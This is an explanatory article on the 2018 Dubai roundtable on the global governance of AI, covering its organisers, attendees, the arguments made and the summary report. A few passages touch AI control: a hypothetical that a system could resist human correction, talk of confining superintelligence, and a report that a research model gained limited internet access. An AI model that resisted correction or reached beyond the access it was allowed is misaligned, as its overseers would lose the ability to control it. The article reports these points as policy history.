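# The 2018 Global Governance of AI Roundtable in Dubai: participants, themes and summary report

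## How the roundtable was organised and who took part

The first Global Governance of AI Roundtable took place in Dubai on 10 February 2018. Roughly a hundred officials, researchers, company managers and investors met privately for a day to discuss how countries might jointly steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Omar bin Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI, hosted it. The AI Initiative of The Future Society, a think tank then at the Harvard Kennedy School, helped to organise it. According to The Future Society's press release, *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), the organisers wanted policy recommendations and a roadmap that nations around the world would eventually adopt.

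AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and customs that steer how people develop and use AI. Its instruments are broadly divided into hard law, such as statutes, regulations and treaties, and soft law, which is guidance without legal force, such as technical standards, industry guidelines and codes of conduct. An engineering body can revise a standard without waiting for a parliament, but companies may be free to ignore it. The Future Society argued for a mix of the two in a workshop proposal that it later sent to the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' yearly meeting on internet policy. It argued for working across borders because firms and states racing to build AI first have a reason to skimp on safety and ethics. It also noted that countries, such as India and those in Europe, differ in how much risk they will accept for the sake of growth.

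### The host and the organisers

The UAE has held the World Government Summit, now the World Governments Summit, every year since 2013, according to the UAE Government's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025). The conference is about the future of government and attracts heads of government and of international bodies. The 2018 summit ran from 11 to 13 February at the Madinat Jumeirah resort, according to Zawya's *Artificial Intelligence can be a driver of job growth* (2018). The roundtable took place the day before it opened, on 10 February. The official programme, the World Government Summit's *Shaping Future Governments* (2018), lists it under "Day 00" as the "Global A.I. Governance Workshop", apparently from nine to five, alongside meetings on the UN's development goals and on happiness policy. TradeArabia's *World Government Summit to host AI forum* (2018), published three days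 before the roundtable, used the name "Global AI Governance Forum". All three names seem to refer to the same event.

The government had already been working on AI policy for some months. TradeArabia reported that on 19 October 2017 the UAE became the first country with a minister dedicated to AI. Its AI strategy covered nine sectors, from transport to space, and aimed to make the UAE the country best prepared for the technology. In November a more senior minister, Mohammad Al Gergawi, announced that the UAE would develop global protocols for AI with the World Economic Forum, according to the Forum's *Annual Meeting of the Global Future Councils Ends with Pledge* (2017). It is unclear whether the roundtable was part of that plan, but its aim was much the same.

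Al Olama, the AI minister who convened the roundtable, was also managing director of the summit that hosted it, according to both the programme and his INSEAD biography, *HE Omar Sultan Al Olama*. He had earlier worked in the government's department for the future, where he helped to write national strategies.

The Future Society was a "think-and-do tank" concerned with the effects and governance of new technologies, especially AI. Its president, Nicolas Miailhe, had co-founded its AI Initiative, a network of researchers, students, alumni and industry experts from Harvard and elsewhere. Cyrus Hodes directed the initiative. The Future Society described its role in the roundtable differently at different times. In the press release, it thanked the UAE for inviting it to "contribute" to the organisation and the discussions. In its proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, it said that the minister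 had commissioned it and that it had led the organisation. The two accounts are compatible, since a commissioned think tank may well do most of the work and give the host the credit at the event. The Future Society did not say in either document who paid.

The Future Society presented itself as an independent non-profit, for example in its profile on the job site Idealist, but it had close links to the host. The proposal to the Internet Governance Forum lists Hodes as a speaker for "Government, Asia-Pacific Group", on a panel whose members came from China, the UAE and Western Europe. This suggests that he was by then speaking for the UAE government, although the listing does not give his post.

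### The Global Civic Debate

The Future Society described the roundtable as building on a much larger online consultation about how to govern AI. The consultation ran for seven months in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Russian, on a moderated discussion forum with 21 accompanying events. Seventeen partners took part, including France's data protection authority, the Tencent Research Institute in China and the engineers' association IEEE. The Future Society published the results in September 2018, seven months after the roundtable, as *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*.

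That document lists 2,200 participants, 702 of whom wrote something, with 1,291 written proposals and 2,074 votes. The proposals and votes add up to 3,365, which must be the source of the "more than 3,300 contributions" in the same document. The Internet Governance Forum text wrongly describes these contributions as more than 3,300 proposals for policy recommendations, over two and a half times the number written. The slip is small, but it matters for the roundtable because many of the figures for that event come from the same organisation.

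The debate's recommendations are recorded in more detail than most of what happened in Dubai. The Future Society called for an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and a centre to apply AI to the development goals. It favoured international technical standards as a form of soft law, and wanted governments to explore treaties on data flows, autonomous drones and lethal autonomous weapons. These recommendations came from the online debate, not the roundtable, but the two projects drew on some of the same people. IEEE and H5, which makes AI for legal work, were partners in the debate and had people at the roundtable.

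### Closed doors and one news outlet

The technology news site Futurism published a short report on the day, calling the roundtable a "secretive meeting". A second article the next day described its access as exclusive. Futurism later amended the second article to say that the event was closed-door and that all quotations from it were non-attributable.

Under such a rule, a reporter may repeat what someone said but may not say who said it. Organisers like the rule because it lets officials and company managers think aloud without committing their governments or employers. But it also makes the record much harder to use. For example, Futurism reported that one panellist told the meeting that governments needed to move faster. That would be an admission if the speaker was a regulator, but closer to a sales pitch if the speaker worked for a company selling AI to governments, and readers have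 no way to tell which it was. Phrases such as "the rest agreed" are just as hard to interpret, because they could mean that the whole room agreed or that a few people nodded.

The amended article still quotes Al Olama, Hodes and John C. Havens of IEEE by name. The rule may not have applied to them, since Al Olama was giving the opening address, Havens was talking during a break, and Hodes's remark reads like a prepared statement. Alternatively, the editors may simply have left the names in.

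Futurism also had ties to the summit. The World Government Summit programme lists two of its people, Alex Klokus and Jolene Creighton, as moderators of sessions on the main stages over the following three days, and Klokus's sessions were the ones on AI and government. These ties do not make the reporting false, and the same-day article includes doubts about whether countries need AI ministers at all, which was probably not the message the host wanted. But no account from an outlet without ties to the summit seems to exist.

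The date, hosts, one-day length and closed format are well supported, because the organisers, the programme and Futurism agree on them or at least do not conflict. The arguments made at the meeting are known only from one invited attendee, who quoted mostly unnamed speakers. Claims about the meeting's importance come from its organisers or their guests, so they deserve less weight.

Even the working method is unclear. Miailhe said in the press release that the deliberations had used "collective intelligence methodologies and cognitive tools". The World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable*, a page about the 2019 edition, also refers to a "collective intelligence exercise". The phrase normally means a structured process for gathering and combining many people's proposals, but the organisers did not say in either place whether participants voted, drafted text or just talked. There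 was at least one committee, on AI in the law, under Nicolas Economou, chief executive of H5. Miailhe also mentioned debates on transport, healthcare, energy and finance, so those subjects may have had their own committees.

### How many people came

Three attendance figures are in circulation.

| Source | When | Figure | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurism | On the day | More than 50 | Leading experts in AI |
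| The Future Society, press release | Shortly after the event | Almost 100 | Thinkers, leaders and practitioners of AI |
| Internet Governance Forum, The Future Society's proposal | Later, undated | Over 100 | Experts, scientists, practitioners, investors and regulators |

The lowest figure, Futurism's "more than 50", is the easiest to explain. It would be true even if a hundred people attended, and Futurism may have counted only AI experts, leaving out officials, investors and staff.

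"Almost 100" and "over 100" cannot both be right for the same count. The later figure may include observers or organisers, though The Future Society did not say so. The later passage also repeats long stretches of the press release nearly word for word, including the aim of a roadmap for all nations, so it looks like the old text with a rounder number rather than a new count. Given what happened to the Civic Debate's figures, the earlier number is more reliable. Both of the organisers' accounts mention over 20 countries, which presumably means the countries participants came from, since Futurism named only eight governments.

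### Who was in the room

No full list of participants appears to be public. The longest partial list, in the second Futurism article, ends with the remark that the list goes on, so a country or company missing from it may still have attended.

Futurism reported that officials from Italy, France, Estonia, Canada, Russia, Singapore, Australia and the UAE attended. It named only Al Olama, so the others' rank is unknown, and a minister's presence would mean something different from an embassy attaché's. Its list does not include the United States or China, the two countries whose cooperation a global scheme would most need. Unfortunately, it is unclear from the record whether either sent anyone.

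The international organisations on the list are the United Nations and the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates economic policy. The article does not name either delegate. The OECD already had people in Dubai, as its secretary-general was speaking elsewhere at the summit that same Saturday.

IEEE sent Havens, who ran its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. The initiative was drafting ethical guidance for the engineers who design these systems, a clear example of soft law.

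The industry participants included managers from IBM Watson, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon AI and OpenAI, which was then a non-profit research laboratory. Nest, a maker of connected home devices, and Drive.ai, a self-driving car start-up, were also represented. The named company researchers were Francesca Rossi of IBM, who had publicly argued for a partnership between people and machines, and Anima Anandkumar, a principal scientist at Amazon AI. Economou also came from industry, and said in the press release that his company had built AI for lawyers for nearly 20 years.

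The best-known academic was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He was concerned with how to specify a machine's purpose correctly, because a capable machine will effectively carry out even a badly chosen instruction. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a funder of research on risks from AI, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Futurism also listed Sui Yang Phang among the luminaries, without giving an affiliation.

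Several of these people had other business in Dubai. The World Government Summit programme lists Russell as speaking on AI and cities on 12 February, and Anandkumar as on a panel that day with the president of Drive.ai. The organisers could evidently draw on speakers who were coming anyway. The programme also lists other AI speakers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, but neither Futurism nor the organisers place them at the roundtable.

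In his summary of the guests, Miailhe listed scientists, governments, multilateral organisations, regulators, think tanks, industry leaders and investors. He did not mention trade unions, consumer groups or human rights organisations, though some may have attended under another label. The only civil society participants on record were think tanks and professional bodies.

### Was it the first?

The press release's headline called the roundtable the "world's first" international forum on the global governance of AI. The obvious rival for that title is the AI for Good Global Summit, which the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs innovation prizes, held in Geneva on 7–9 June 2017. According to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), the summit brought together 500 people and some twenty UN agencies, with webcasts and more than 45 journalists.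 Speakers included Amnesty International and the UN human rights office. The organisers also called it the first inclusive global dialogue on how AI could benefit humanity.

The Geneva meeting was mainly about what AI could do for the UN's development goals, but governance came up repeatedly. Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation programme, foresaw international soft law on AI and possibly a convention. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that no multilateral rules covered military AI. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that any fixed set of rules could keep up with the technology. Russell and Rossi both spoke in Geneva, eight months before they went to Dubai.

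The roundtable also had smaller precedents. Digital Asia Hub, a research group, ran a 90-minute session on the same subject, the *IGF Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and Governance*, at the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva, held on 17–21 December 2017. The forum had at least one other panel on the ethics of AI, *Social Responsibilities and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Before that, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, had gathered leading AI researchers at private conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in January 2017. Tallinn took part in the Asilomar meeting (CSER, 2017), which produced a set of AI safety principles. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described the meeting as one of many AI summits taking place outside the traditional channels of global governance.

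The "world's first" claim is therefore wrong if it refers to international discussion of AI governance. More narrowly, Dubai may have been the first international meeting convened by a national minister for AI, devoted entirely to global governance and intended to produce a roadmap for states. That is partly true by definition, because the UAE had created the first such ministerial post less than four months earlier. In its later Internet Governance Forum proposal, The Future Society referred more modestly and uncontroversially to the first roundtable on the global governance of AI at the 2018 summit.

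## The views argued on how AI should be governed

Almost everyone quoted from the roundtable thought governments had to act soon. Al Olama told the opening session that the last threat this serious had led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and that the stakes were now higher. Havens told Futurism during a break that "it has to happen now". They agreed much less on what governments should do. Four broad views came up, and a government could act on all of them at once: that states should restrict some AI research, that they should reward and fund the safer kinds instead, that shared norms and standards should come first, and that every state should have a minister for AI.

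Participants also discussed particular sectors, but neither Miailhe, in The Future Society's press release, nor Futurism reported what anyone said about transport, healthcare or energy. More is on record about finance and law, because Economou, the chair of the law committee, gave a long interview the following week. The interview, *The AI body snatchers have already taken over*, appeared in American Banker, a banking trade newspaper, which probably explains why so much of it is about credit.

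### Restricting some research

The case for restricting AI is the least documented. Futurism reported that participants argued over whether certain kinds of AI research could be banned, and found the subject frustrating, but it did not quote anyone proposing a specific ban. The closest example is in a third Futurism article, in which a man suggested late in one session that states could regulate AI, since people had already chosen not to modify human genomes.

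His point is stronger if the restriction covers only a few kinds of work. Some research has few harmless uses, and even an imperfectly enforced ban on it helps, because it makes the work slower, more expensive and harder to staff. Researchers may also help enforce a ban. VCDNP (2019), a Vienna centre for work on disarmament, cited an open letter against AI weapons, with over 22,000 endorsers, which stated that most AI researchers had no interest in building such weapons. Tallinn, who attended the roundtable, endorsed the letter, but Futurism did not report whether he raised the subject in Dubai.

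The other reason for restricting research is the fear of losing control. Participants discussed whether humans could ever take power back from a "truly sentient" AI, according to Futurism, which described the whole day as preparation for humans no longer being the only sentient species. This confuses whether a system can feel anything with whether people can correct it or switch it off. A system with no feelings could still resist correction if its goals gave it a reason to. Control matters more for policy, because governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt someone, and that approach fails if the first serious mistake is permanent.

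Futurism did not record an answer. Economou thought the problem was distant. In a talk about two months later, reported in Diplomatic Courier's *Governing the Ascent of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, was unlikely in the foreseeable future. That was a common view in 2018, but far fewer people would state it with confidence now.

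### Rewarding safe research and investing in it

According to Futurism's next-day article, the attendees agreed that bans do not work and that states should use money instead. The argument seems to go like this:

1. History shows that nobody can stop scientific and technological progress.
2. When states ban or over-regulate research, people carry on with it in hidden places.
3. Hidden research is more dangerous than research in the open.
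4. States can draw researchers towards work with the most benefit and least risk by rewarding it.
5. States that invest heavily in AI themselves can keep pace with companies, and so foresee and prevent problems.

Futurism did not spell out the third premise, but the argument needs it. Otherwise it would not matter where the research went.

The strongest argument for this approach is that it would give governments information they need. Inspectors cannot check a laboratory they do not know about, and a government with no AI researchers of its own has to rely on what companies say their systems can do. The approach also has a practical advantage over a ban because each state can start without waiting for a treaty.

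The first and fourth premises are hard to reconcile, however. If funding can attract researchers to some kinds of work, then a lack of funding or the risk of prosecution can presumably deter them from others. The fourth premise also assumes that officials can tell in advance which research is low-risk. On the fifth premise, heavy state investment might speed up the work that the state is trying to keep up with. Even if all five premises were true, a government could both reward safe research and ban a narrow range of dangerous research.

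The agreement may also have been weaker than it sounds. Futurism reported in its same-day article that some participants were wary of financial incentives, fearing they would leave governments with less oversight. One panellist asked whether it was acceptable for governments to lag behind industry when AI posed so many risks. Another proposed complete open access to AI to put everyone on the same level, but others replied that this would also help people with bad intentions. This led to a suggestion to reward only specific tasks and open up only specific things. Keeping some research from the public is a mild restriction, so the participants can't have opposed all restriction.

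### Can anyone hold research back?

The human genome was the only historical example that Futurism quoted from the closed meeting. Futurism objected that China had no strong rules on gene editing and that trials were already under way there. But trials that edit patients' cells do not create changes that children inherit, and the panellist was probably thinking of embryos. A better test came nine months later, in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. He had worked largely in secret, as the second premise predicts. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and embryo editing did not become a normal fertility treatment, so the restraint mostly held.

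Abdulaziz Al Jaziri of the Dubai Future Foundation told The National in November 2019 that banning the printing press out of fear had put "this civilisation on hold for a long time". The newspaper reported that authorities had outlawed Arabic printing until the 18th century, though historians disagree about how strict the ban was. If Al Jaziri is right, the ban worked for centuries, which contradicts the claim that nobody can hold technology back. His example is a good warning against banning something useful. It also supports a weaker version of the attendees' argument, because printers elsewhere carried on and their societies benefited.

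Restraint by a single company tends to move work elsewhere. Google ended its part in Project Maven, a US military AI programme, in 2018 after its employees objected, according to VCDNP. The Pentagon continued with other contractors. The work was not hidden, though, and the new contractors were well-known firms. The best-known attempt to stop several companies at once did not really test the argument either. A group of prominent technologists called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, but nobody put it in place, as Fortune (2024) reported. That shows how hard it is to get developers to agree to stop, but not what they would do under a ban.

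Newer evidence comes from a 2026 US rule, in effect since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The work had moved to avoid the earlier controls, as the Dubai attendees would have expected, but to places that regulators could identify. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost the overseas access entirely. On that estimate, the loss would slow Moonshot's releases considerably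 but not stop them.

OpenAI has also shown that a leading developer can pause its work. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But the pause was brief and voluntary, and it did not bind competitors. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law, so it is not yet known whether developers would obey it, leave the country or hide.

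AI may still be harder to restrict than gene editing or printing. A clinic that edits embryos needs patients, and its work eventually results in a child, whereas anyone with a copy of a trained model can make another and run it on any suitable computer. AI research can also serve both good and bad ends. *John C. Havens Interview* (Conn, 2017) records Havens's example of an engineer who had to state on a form whether his robot could have a military use. The engineer had to answer yes, but Havens pointed out that someone who made shovels would have to do the same. The commercial rewards are also far larger for AI than for editing embryos.

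These are good reasons to doubt that states could suppress small models or methods that researchers have already published. They are weaker for the most capable models, because training those takes large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can license. So states can probably slow the most expensive research for a few years, especially if the main chip-making countries cooperate. The attendees' claim that restraint is impossible goes too far, but they were right that some of the work would move elsewhere.

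### Norms and standards first

Economou worried most about decisions that people were already handing to machines. Unlike a judge or a loan officer, a machine has no conscience or professional duties, and nobody can hold it to account. He told American Banker that people were surrendering such decisions irreversibly, in every area of life, before society had agreed on any norms for doing so.

Economou's main example was the Loomis case in Wisconsin, in which a judge sentenced a man after a secret algorithm had rated him a high risk to society. He objected that the public could not know how the algorithm worked or whether the judge was competent to understand it. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 but ruled that judges must not let such a score decide a sentence and must receive warnings about its limits. So the courts were a little better prepared than he suggested, although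 the algorithm stayed secret.

He saw the same problem in credit scoring, where lenders rely on algorithms that applicants cannot examine or challenge and that may repeat old biases in the data. He compared this to the mortgage crisis of 2008, when people relied on technical models that nobody really understood. He still wanted lenders to use AI. He thought it could bring credit to some 600 million people in India who could not get it, and he saw this as a reason to govern AI well.

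Economou proposed starting with a society's values, deriving ethical principles from them, and only then making policy. His principles included accountability, transparency and competence, meaning that people who use a system should know how to use it. The most practical principle called for a simple measure of whether a system works, which a patient or a defendant could understand. He later wrote *Four Principles for the Trustworthy Adoption of AI in Legal Systems* on the same subject with Lach, a former general counsel of IEEE.

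Havens had made a related argument ten months before the roundtable. He told Conn that people who disagree about what "safe" means can still agree on how to verify it, for example through a certificate with a list of checks. A buyer can then see which checks a manufacturer has passed and ask about the rest. He also wanted safety to include privacy and mental wellbeing. He said he would choose a self-driving car partly on proof that it did not harvest data about his face and eye movements. His argument is the best case for starting with standards, because engineers can use them before governments have settled any of the larger questions. Havens admitted that principles tend to become vaguer as people try to make them universal.

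In a session on rules for AI at the Dubai roundtable, one panellist claimed that ethics was the same everywhere, since nobody thinks killing is good. Others immediately disagreed. One replied that countries differ widely on privacy and do not agree on rights for women and minorities. Another suggested that regions first agree on their own ethics and then look for common ground. A third said the talks were pointless until the participants decided what they valued, because governments and investors wanted such different things from AI. Some also thought it was too early for a single global body.

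One participant questioned whether the group could speak for the world. He said it was mostly Western, with one person from Japan, and he was not sure how many came from the global south. The group's makeup was also a problem for Economou's position, because the meeting was a private one of officials and company managers. He wanted ordinary citizens, philosophers and psychologists to help set the norms, and thought industry had too much at stake to do it alone.

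Economou responded to the disagreement over values by calling for norms that were "global, but culturally adaptive". The World Government Summit used nearly the same phrase about the roundtable a year later. The idea is attractive, and it may well work for matters like privacy settings, where countries can apply different rules without much harm to each other. It is less convincing for the rights of women and minorities. If a norm can adapt wherever governments disagree, it will be weakest where people most need it. Havens suggested starting from established UN human rights rules, which at least gives everyone a common text to debate.

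The two men were not independent voices, as *AI and the Law with Nicolas Economou* (Vaziri, 2018) lists Economou as co-chair of the law committee in Havens's IEEE initiative and as a senior adviser to The Future Society's AI Initiative. The norms-first view may look more prominent than it was at the roundtable because its supporters were close to the organisers and spoke to journalists under their own names.

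In February 2019 the World Government Summit hosted a session in which IEEE and a UNESCO ethics commission exchanged their frameworks, according to the summit's *A.I. Ethics Roundtable in Partnership with UNESCO & IEEE* (2019). In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, Burri (2022) argued that general ethical norms on AI were passing into domestic law without going through international law. If so, norms can matter even without a treaty, but each legislature decides which ones to adopt.

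### A minister for AI

Futurism's same-day article quoted a panellist who told the meeting that countries needed an AI minister "like Dubai does". The remark complimented the host, but there is also a serious argument for having such a minister. A health ministry deals with medical AI and a transport ministry with self-driving cars, and possibly nobody in the government looks at the technology as a whole. Someone also has to decide which research to reward and which to open up. Futurism concluded that the AI minister was the intuitive answer, although it is unclear whether the group or the reporter reached that conclusion.

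Other participants were unconvinced and asked whether a government with a minister for AI would also need one for DNA. They argued for smaller, more specific measures. A health regulator, for example, already knows a lot about medicine and might learn about AI more easily than a new ministry could learn about hospitals. A minister whose job is to make the country a leader in AI may also have a conflict of interest when it comes to restraining it, though Futurism did not report anyone raising this concern.

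Al Olama's post has since grown, and the UAE Government's 2025 white paper gives his title as minister of state for artificial intelligence, digital economy and remote work applications. Egypt sent its communications minister to the round table the paper describes, and Lithuania sent the chancellor of its government. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that states can take part in these discussions without a separate AI ministry. However, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a US Department of Artificial Intelligence, so people who want to stop the most advanced AI may also want a government department for AI.

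### What speakers said in public

Several of the roundtable's guests spoke at the public summit over the next three days. Those talks are on record under the speakers' names, but are not evidence of what the speakers argued in private.

Russell spoke about AI in cities. He was optimistic about the benefits but warned against too much confidence in models of how a city works, according to TradeArabia's *AI’s opportunities, limitations in focus at summit* (2018). He also thought designers should allow for great uncertainty about a system's objectives, and he mentioned the danger of "progressive enfeeblement", presumably meaning that people would gradually lose the ability to run things themselves. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, discussed how governments could confine superintelligent systems. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, wanted governments to be slow to regulate.

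Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars, spoke in a session called "Can We Govern AI?", which Al Olama moderated. According to a press release on Zawya, his answer was mostly about education. Anandkumar also wanted governments to educate their citizens, and called on policymakers to "globalize and democratize" AI. Carol Reiley, the president of Drive.ai, asked countries to move quickly and invest time and money in innovators. Her request resembles the investment half of the view that Futurism attributed to the roundtable, and her company stood to gain from such investment.

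Bostrom, whom no source places at the roundtable, said at the summit that humanity might get only one chance to control superintelligence, but also that it was "still too early really for governments to get involved in a big way", according to Saudi Gazette's *The Future of superintelligence Is far from Clear, says futurist* (2018). For the time being, he wanted them to fund basic research on the problem and deal with more immediate matters, such as medical data and driverless cars. These views are consistent if regulators would not yet know what to require, but his approach depends on someone noticing in time that governments need to act. The National's *Governments must control the rise of artificial intelligence, experts say* conveyed more urgency, reporting that one of the summit's main themes was the fear that AI would outpace regulation.

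## The summary report and its plan for international coordination

The organisers wrote up the first roundtable in "Summary Report - Dubai Global Governance of AI Roundtable". The full text does not appear to be publicly available. The best guide to its contents is a short digest in a briefing by the organisers. Juárez Mojica (2019), a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, attached the briefing to his report on his trip to the second roundtable a year later. The briefing does not give the summary report's authors or length.

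### What the organisers disclosed

The digest has four "key insights":

1. AI governance should rest on human values. Central values such as equal rights and dignity come first, then ethical principles, then norms and laws, and finally technical standards, codes of practice and controls.
2. People must keep some control over AI systems, though how much will vary with the system and over time.
3. Measures of how well AI works should make sense to people without technical training, and measures of its impact should cover well-being as well as GDP.
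4. Governments have several practical tools. These include regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products under supervision, data exchanges that give people control over their data, and government-sponsored evaluations of AI systems.

The first and third points closely resemble Economou's proposals in American Banker. He may have influenced the report, or he and the organisers may have thought alike, since he also advised The Future Society's AI Initiative.

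The organisers left the hardest parts of the first point as questions about who has the legitimacy to make rules based on collective values and how many values the world wants to uphold. Participants had disagreed about this in Dubai, and the report does not seem to have settled it.

Government-sponsored evaluation is probably the idea that has held up best. Several governments now run institutes that test advanced AI models, which gives them some information that does not come from the developers. The digest does not explain who would have carried out the evaluations or whether companies would have had to cooperate.

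The digest omits some of the roundtable's liveliest arguments, about bans on research, payments for safe research and ministers for AI, even though Futurism had reported that the attendees agreed on the payments. The full report may cover all three. The agreement may also have been limited to one session, or the organisers may have chosen to leave out the most contentious subjects.

The organisers labelled only five items as recommendations, all of them topics for further study: education, trust, privacy, competence and bias. Under competence, for example, they asked how to ensure that the people who deploy AI have the right skills. These are sensible research questions, but a minister could do little with them directly. The digest also contains nothing about how countries should coordinate, whether through a treaty, a new body or shared standards.

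### The "revolving global platform"

The Future Society described the plan for coordination in a later proposal to the Internet Governance Forum. According to the proposal, the roundtable produced a "highly visible and actionable report and action plan", which went to the UAE's AI minister and was meant "to create a revolving global platform for AI governance". The Future Society did not explain in the proposal how the platform would work. It is also unclear whether the action plan was a separate document or part of the summary report.

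"Revolving" could mean that the forum would move from country to country. That would give more governments a stake in it, but each host could also change the agenda to suit itself. Or it could mean only that the forum would meet repeatedly. The organisers' 2019 briefing fits the second meaning better. In it, they aimed to make the roundtable "the world's authoritative forum" on AI governance. They argued that this required a meeting every year because AI governance is complex and involves many groups, so policymakers need to keep learning and adapting.

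This is a good argument for a permanent forum, but it does not show why that forum should be the Dubai roundtable. International bodies usually get their authority from governments that agree to join them and accept their procedures. Participants attended the roundtable by invitation, and no government other than the host seems to have given it a mandate.

To support its proposal for a workshop at the Internet Governance Forum, The Future Society also made a wider case for global governance, based on the race between firms and states and the need to mix soft and hard law. It raised the idea of "governance through algorithms", in which people would use AI to help govern themselves. It did not attribute these points to the Dubai report.

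The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, written before the 2019 summit, was more specific. It called an intergovernmental panel on AI "a natural evolution of the Roundtable". The panel would help governments and companies understand AI and its effects on society, and so provide a framework for future regulation. It noted that France's President Macron had called for an "IPCC for Artificial Intelligence" in March 2018, and said that the UAE's AI Office was working with others towards such a body.

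The IPCC is the UN's climate panel. Its scientists review existing research and governments approve the summaries, but it does not make or enforce rules. The strategy called for a framework that was "more tangible and enforceable", which would take more than a scientific panel. Its plan is still the most concrete one for coordination that any source connects to the roundtable, but it came from the host government after the event, so it does not show what the participants recommended.

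Canada and France took up the panel idea in December 2018, and it became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The UAE was not among the partnership's founding members. In July 2024 the partnership combined with the OECD, according to the OECD, and so became part of an existing organization instead of remaining a separate body.

### The second roundtable

The organisers prepared for the second roundtable more thoroughly than existing accounts describe for the first. According to the briefing that Juárez Mojica attached, they planned to start in October 2018 with a welcome call, then hold two rounds of calls for each of 14 topics. The first round would gather participants' expertise for background papers, and the second would prepare them for the roundtable. Each participant chose four topics. These plans partly explain what the phrase "collective intelligence exercise" meant in practice,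 at least for 2019.

The meeting took place on 10 February 2019 with 250 experts, about two and a half times as many as the year before. It aimed to gather information about AI, its effects and the policies governments had adopted, and to turn this into a governance framework, policy options and practical guidelines for the UAE and other governments. It also aimed to become the authoritative forum already mentioned.

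Only one of the planned topics was explicitly about international cooperation. The organisers called it "IP AI", which probably stood for an international panel on AI. Other topics included geopolitics, AI in the courts and the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Participants' accounts suggest a wide-ranging discussion. Juárez Mojica joined a session on whether regulators should write AI standards themselves or adopt standards that academics and industry had already written. Participants discussed both as forms of light regulation. In a session on civil drones, he suggested that operators could pay for the necessary infrastructure through licence fees, as telecommunications companies do for radio spectrum. One country could try this fairly easily without a global agreement.

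Havrda (2019) proposed in *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* that countries build AGI together in a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. Havrda, who worked on policy at the AI company GoodAI, thought it would bring together the best researchers under the highest possible security. He also wanted agreements on how to share the benefits, perhaps through a separate body representing governments, businesses, NGOs and the public.

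A joint laboratory would reduce the pressure to race if the main competitors joined. Havrda recognised that private developers would need incentives to take part. However, the laboratory would also concentrate a very powerful technology in one place, and a government that doubted the others' good faith might keep its own secret programme. Havrda presented the idea as one of his takeaways, so it is unclear how many participants supported it.

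Havrda's subcommittee dealt with jobs and the economy. It discussed requiring a human in some personal services, as well as a "tax on attention" for companies whose products take up a lot of users' time. He thanked Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, among others. So at least one union representative took part in the second roundtable, whereas none is on record at the first.

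Another participant, Daniel Faggella of the research firm Emerj, attended a session on AGI chaired by Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. Emerj (2019) reported that Faggella was impressed by how well groups such as IEEE and The Future Society got along, but suspected they would start fighting once their recommendations began to influence regulation and it became clear that only one set of ideas could win in a given country.

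The UAE's AI strategy had promised that the working groups would present their results to a panel of ministers. None of these three participants mentioned such a presentation or an agreed framework. The World Government Summit described the roundtable as still "developing" a framework with "international legitimacy". There seems to be no public record of a third roundtable, although the organisers may have held one privately.

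### The OECD's meeting in the same week

An expert group convened by the OECD was drafting principles for AI at the same time. It met for the fourth and last time on 8 and 9 February 2019 in Dubai, at the same hotel as the roundtable. According to Juárez Mojica, who attended both, the group reviewed the whole text and approved it in general terms.

The OECD's results are much easier to trace than the roundtable's. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Ministers adopted it on 22 May, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it the following month. It is not legally binding, and it contains five principles for developers and users of AI and five recommendations for governments.

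The two projects used the same hotel and involved some of the same people. The OECD thanked the UAE's AI ministry for hosting a meeting, and its list of experts includes Miailhe and Hodes, who had both helped to organise the first roundtable. Hodes is listed as an adviser to the UAE's AI minister, which confirms that he worked for the host government by then. The OECD also recommended controlled environments for testing AI, safe ways to share data and a role for human judgement, which all resemble points in the digest of the Dubai report.

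None of this shows that the roundtable influenced the OECD. The second roundtable can't have shaped the text the experts approved, because it took place the day after they finished. The first might have shaped it through Miailhe or Hodes, but the OECD had been working on AI policy since 2016 and does not mention the roundtable in its account of how it developed the recommendation. Sandboxes and human oversight were also common ideas by 2019.

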